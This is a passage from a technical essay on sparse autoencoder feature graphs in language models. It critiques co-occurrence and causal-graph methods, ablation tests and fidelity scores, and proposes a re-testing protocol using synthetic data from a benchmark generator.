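Features in the same lobe also tend to have similar dictionary directions. Clusters based on co-occurrence agreed with clusters based on direction, at a level 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. This is overwhelming evidence that co-occurrence and geometry are related. It doesn't show that any edge is direct, because the kind of document can be a common cause of both features, and a conditional graph is meant to remove common causes.

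Winnicki and colleagues built their graphs from a biology textbook, using SAEs with about 65,000 features at layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model. They first removed features that were just as active in history and geology textbooks, along with others that didn't fit the subject. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature, and present in a paragraph or chapter if it is present in any sentence there. They then joined features by Jaccard similarity at each scale and kept the strongest neighbours.

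The meaning of an edge depends on the scale at which co-occurrence is measured. If two features each occur in only one sentence of the textbook, and those are different sentences in the same chapter, their Jaccard similarity is 1 at the chapter level and 0 at the sentence level. A chapter-level edge supports only the claim that the textbook covers both concepts in the same chapters.

The map places material from the same chapter close together. Winnicki and colleagues treat this as evidence that the graph recovers real structure, and they didn't use chapter labels to arrange the map. But they acknowledge that the filter took into account how strongly each feature was concentrated in particular chapters, so some of the agreement between the map and the chapters comes from the filter.

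Automatically written labels describe the relation between two features, based on sentences where both occur. Such a label describes the text, even if it also describes biology accurately.

The second graph connects the two layers through a transcoder, a sparse network that here maps the activation vector at layer 20 to the one at layer 21. An edge means that some transcoder unit reads from the first feature's direction and writes to the second's, and that the unit and both features are active on the chosen sentence. Such an edge supports a claim about mechanism better than co-occurrence does, provided the transcoder is a faithful substitute for the layer, but it involves no test of conditional independence.

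### What an ablation can test

An edge between two features in the same layer can't be checked directly by ablating one and watching the other. The encoder computes both from the same activation vector, so setting one feature's activation to zero leaves the other unchanged. Subtracting the first feature's direction from the vector and running the encoder again would change the second by an amount that depends on how much their directions overlap, which can be measured without a graph.

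Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, report an intervention test for graphs within one layer. For each of three reasoning benchmarks, they averaged GPT-2 Medium's layer-12 activation vectors within each of 300 examples and trained a TopK SAE with 256 features, 13 of them active per example. They then fitted a directed acyclic graph to the 64 most frequently active features. They chose the edge weights $W$ to minimise the error of the linear prediction $C \approx CW$, where $C$ holds the feature activations, with penalties for dense or cyclic graphs. The three graphs had between 226 and 260 edges.

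The Causal Fidelity Score compares the features with the most outgoing edges to randomly chosen ones. It measures how much the predicted activations of a feature's children change when that feature is set to zero, then takes the ratio of this change between the two groups.

| How the features were chosen | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing edges in the graph | 5.65 |
| Highest activation variance | 3.38 |
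| Highest activation | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

However, features are set to zero only in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the prediction for its child $j$ by exactly $W_{ij}$ times the activation of $i$. The score therefore compares the sizes of fitted weights and activations, and it would be the same even if the edges had no counterpart in GPT-2.

The comparison group makes the score even harder to interpret. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that random features often have no outgoing edges, so their effect is zero and the ratio reaches its upper limit of 10. If half of the random features had no outgoing edges, those pairs alone would bring the average to about 5. But applying the same formula to two random groups should then give at least 2.5, not the reported 1.03. Meherab and colleagues don't resolve this discrepancy, but they do suggest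 drawing random features only from those with outgoing edges, which would be a fairer comparison.

Intervening in the language model supports a different kind of claim than a statistical graph does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that data on how features vary with a model's output generally don't determine what an intervention will do. Natural text moves the activation vector in only some directions, so two models could respond identically to every naturally occurring vector but differently to an edited one. No statistic computed from natural text could distinguish the two models. This includes feature graphs, which use even less information because they leave out the model's output.

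Guo and colleagues removed single features in four combinations of model and SAE, and compared the effect on the answer's log-probability with two predictions. Where there was an effect, a prediction from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation. The regression probably did worse than chance because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

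An ablation effect doesn't imply an edge either. Suppose two features are independent in the corpus, but later layers use both to choose the next word. Removing either one changes the output, yet they have no edge. If the mix of documents changes so that the two features often occur together, they gain an edge, but the effect of removing either one from a given sentence stays the same. Node ablation, as in the test that Yin and colleagues ran on GPT-2, can show that a set of features matters for a task, but not which members of the set should be joined.

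A failed ablation is also ambiguous, because the group of features could still be real. Bhalla and colleagues argue that if several features tile a manifold, changing only one may push the activation vector off the manifold instead of along it.

An intervention can directly test only cross-layer edges. One could remove the "hunger/thirst" feature from layer 11 of GPT-2, let the model compute layer 12, and check whether the "-self" feature there changes on the same token. The result would be evidence for or against a causal edge between those features, but it would not show whether they are conditionally independent in natural text.

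### Re-testing an existing graph

A good place to start a re-test would be the 302 most stable edges of the LessWrong graph, since they involve only 227 features. Those features form 25,651 possible pairs, with about 103,000 pairwise hurdle coefficients, compared with 34 billion for the full dictionary.

1. **Add likely common causes.** For each edge, include any broader feature that fires on most of the tokens where both endpoints fire. Otherwise the smaller graph will contain new indirect edges.
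2. **Fit four regressions to the same tokens.** Use linear regression on the activations, linear regression on the on/off indicators, logistic regression on the indicators, and a hurdle regression. Tune each to produce the same number of edges.
3. **Condition on token and topic.** Add the current token, the previous token and the type of document as predictors without a penalty. Lobes like those of Li and colleagues could supply the document types.
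4. **Resample whole documents.** Use enough of them that even the rarest feature fires many times in each resample.
5. **Repeat on a second SAE.** Train it on the same activation vectors from a different random start, match the features, and compare both edges and groups.
6. **Run everything on synthetic data** with a known graph.

The second step helps locate the source of each disagreement. An edge that disappears when the activations become indicators depends on their magnitudes. An edge that survives that change but disappears under logistic regression probably came from a curved relationship. An edge that appears only in the hurdle graph suggests a link between magnitudes, or between firing and magnitude.

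For the fifth step, suppose 60% of the features have a match, so about 109 of the 302 edges can be compared. Only 1.2% of all pairs have an edge, so only one or two of these would recur by chance. Even 30 recurring edges would be strong evidence that the graph reflects more than the quirks of a single SAE.

### Synthetic data with known dependence

The generator in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) could be used for the last step. It is designed to test SAEs, but it also records which features truly fire on each sample. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 firing at a time. The generator produces each sample in four stages.

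1. Draw a hidden Gaussian value $g_i$ for every feature from a distribution with correlation matrix $\Sigma$.
2. Let feature $i$ fire if $g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is its chosen firing rate. Correlated hidden values produce correlated firing.
3. Draw a magnitude for each firing feature, separately from its hidden value.
4. Apply a hierarchy, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and at most one child of the same parent can fire.

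Adding up the features' directions, scaled by their magnitudes, gives the activation vector on which an SAE can train.

The generator's default settings are unsuitable for testing a graph. To save computation, the generator builds $\Sigma$ from 25 shared factors plus independent noise. The factors are unobserved common causes, so nearly every pair of features has an edge in the true latent graph. It is better to specify a sparse precision matrix for a few hundred features, invert it and rescale the result to a correlation matrix.

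Each method's output must also be compared with its own correct graph. A sparse latent graph still produces extra edges in the firing graph, such as A–B from the chain A–C–B. Without the hierarchy, the firing and activation graphs are the same, because the magnitudes are drawn independently. Independent magnitudes also violate the truncated copula's assumption that a strong activation means a high hidden value.

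The hierarchy provides a clear test of linear graphs. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and siblings can fire together, they are independent given their parent. In the standard version, a child's magnitude is proportional to its parent's activation, so its expected activation is linear in the parent's and a linear graph should leave the siblings unconnected. Without this scaling, the child's expected activation is a step function of the parent's, and false edges should appear between siblings. These edges will be weak unless the researcher also increases the spread of the magnitudes, which by default averages only about an eighth of the mean.

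It would be best to run the pipeline first on the true activations, which tests the graph method alone, and then on a trained SAE's activations, which adds the dictionary's distortions. Any edges that appear only in the second run come from the SAE. The distortions are considerable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 features, and the best of theirs reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the true features, where 1 would be perfect.

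The generator draws every sample independently, so it can't reproduce the clustering of features within documents. To fix that, one could return to the default $\Sigma$, switch off the hierarchy, and hold the 25 shared factors fixed for a thousand samples at a time, like a document's topic. Features would then be dependent across documents but independent within each one, so conditioning on the factors should remove every edge.
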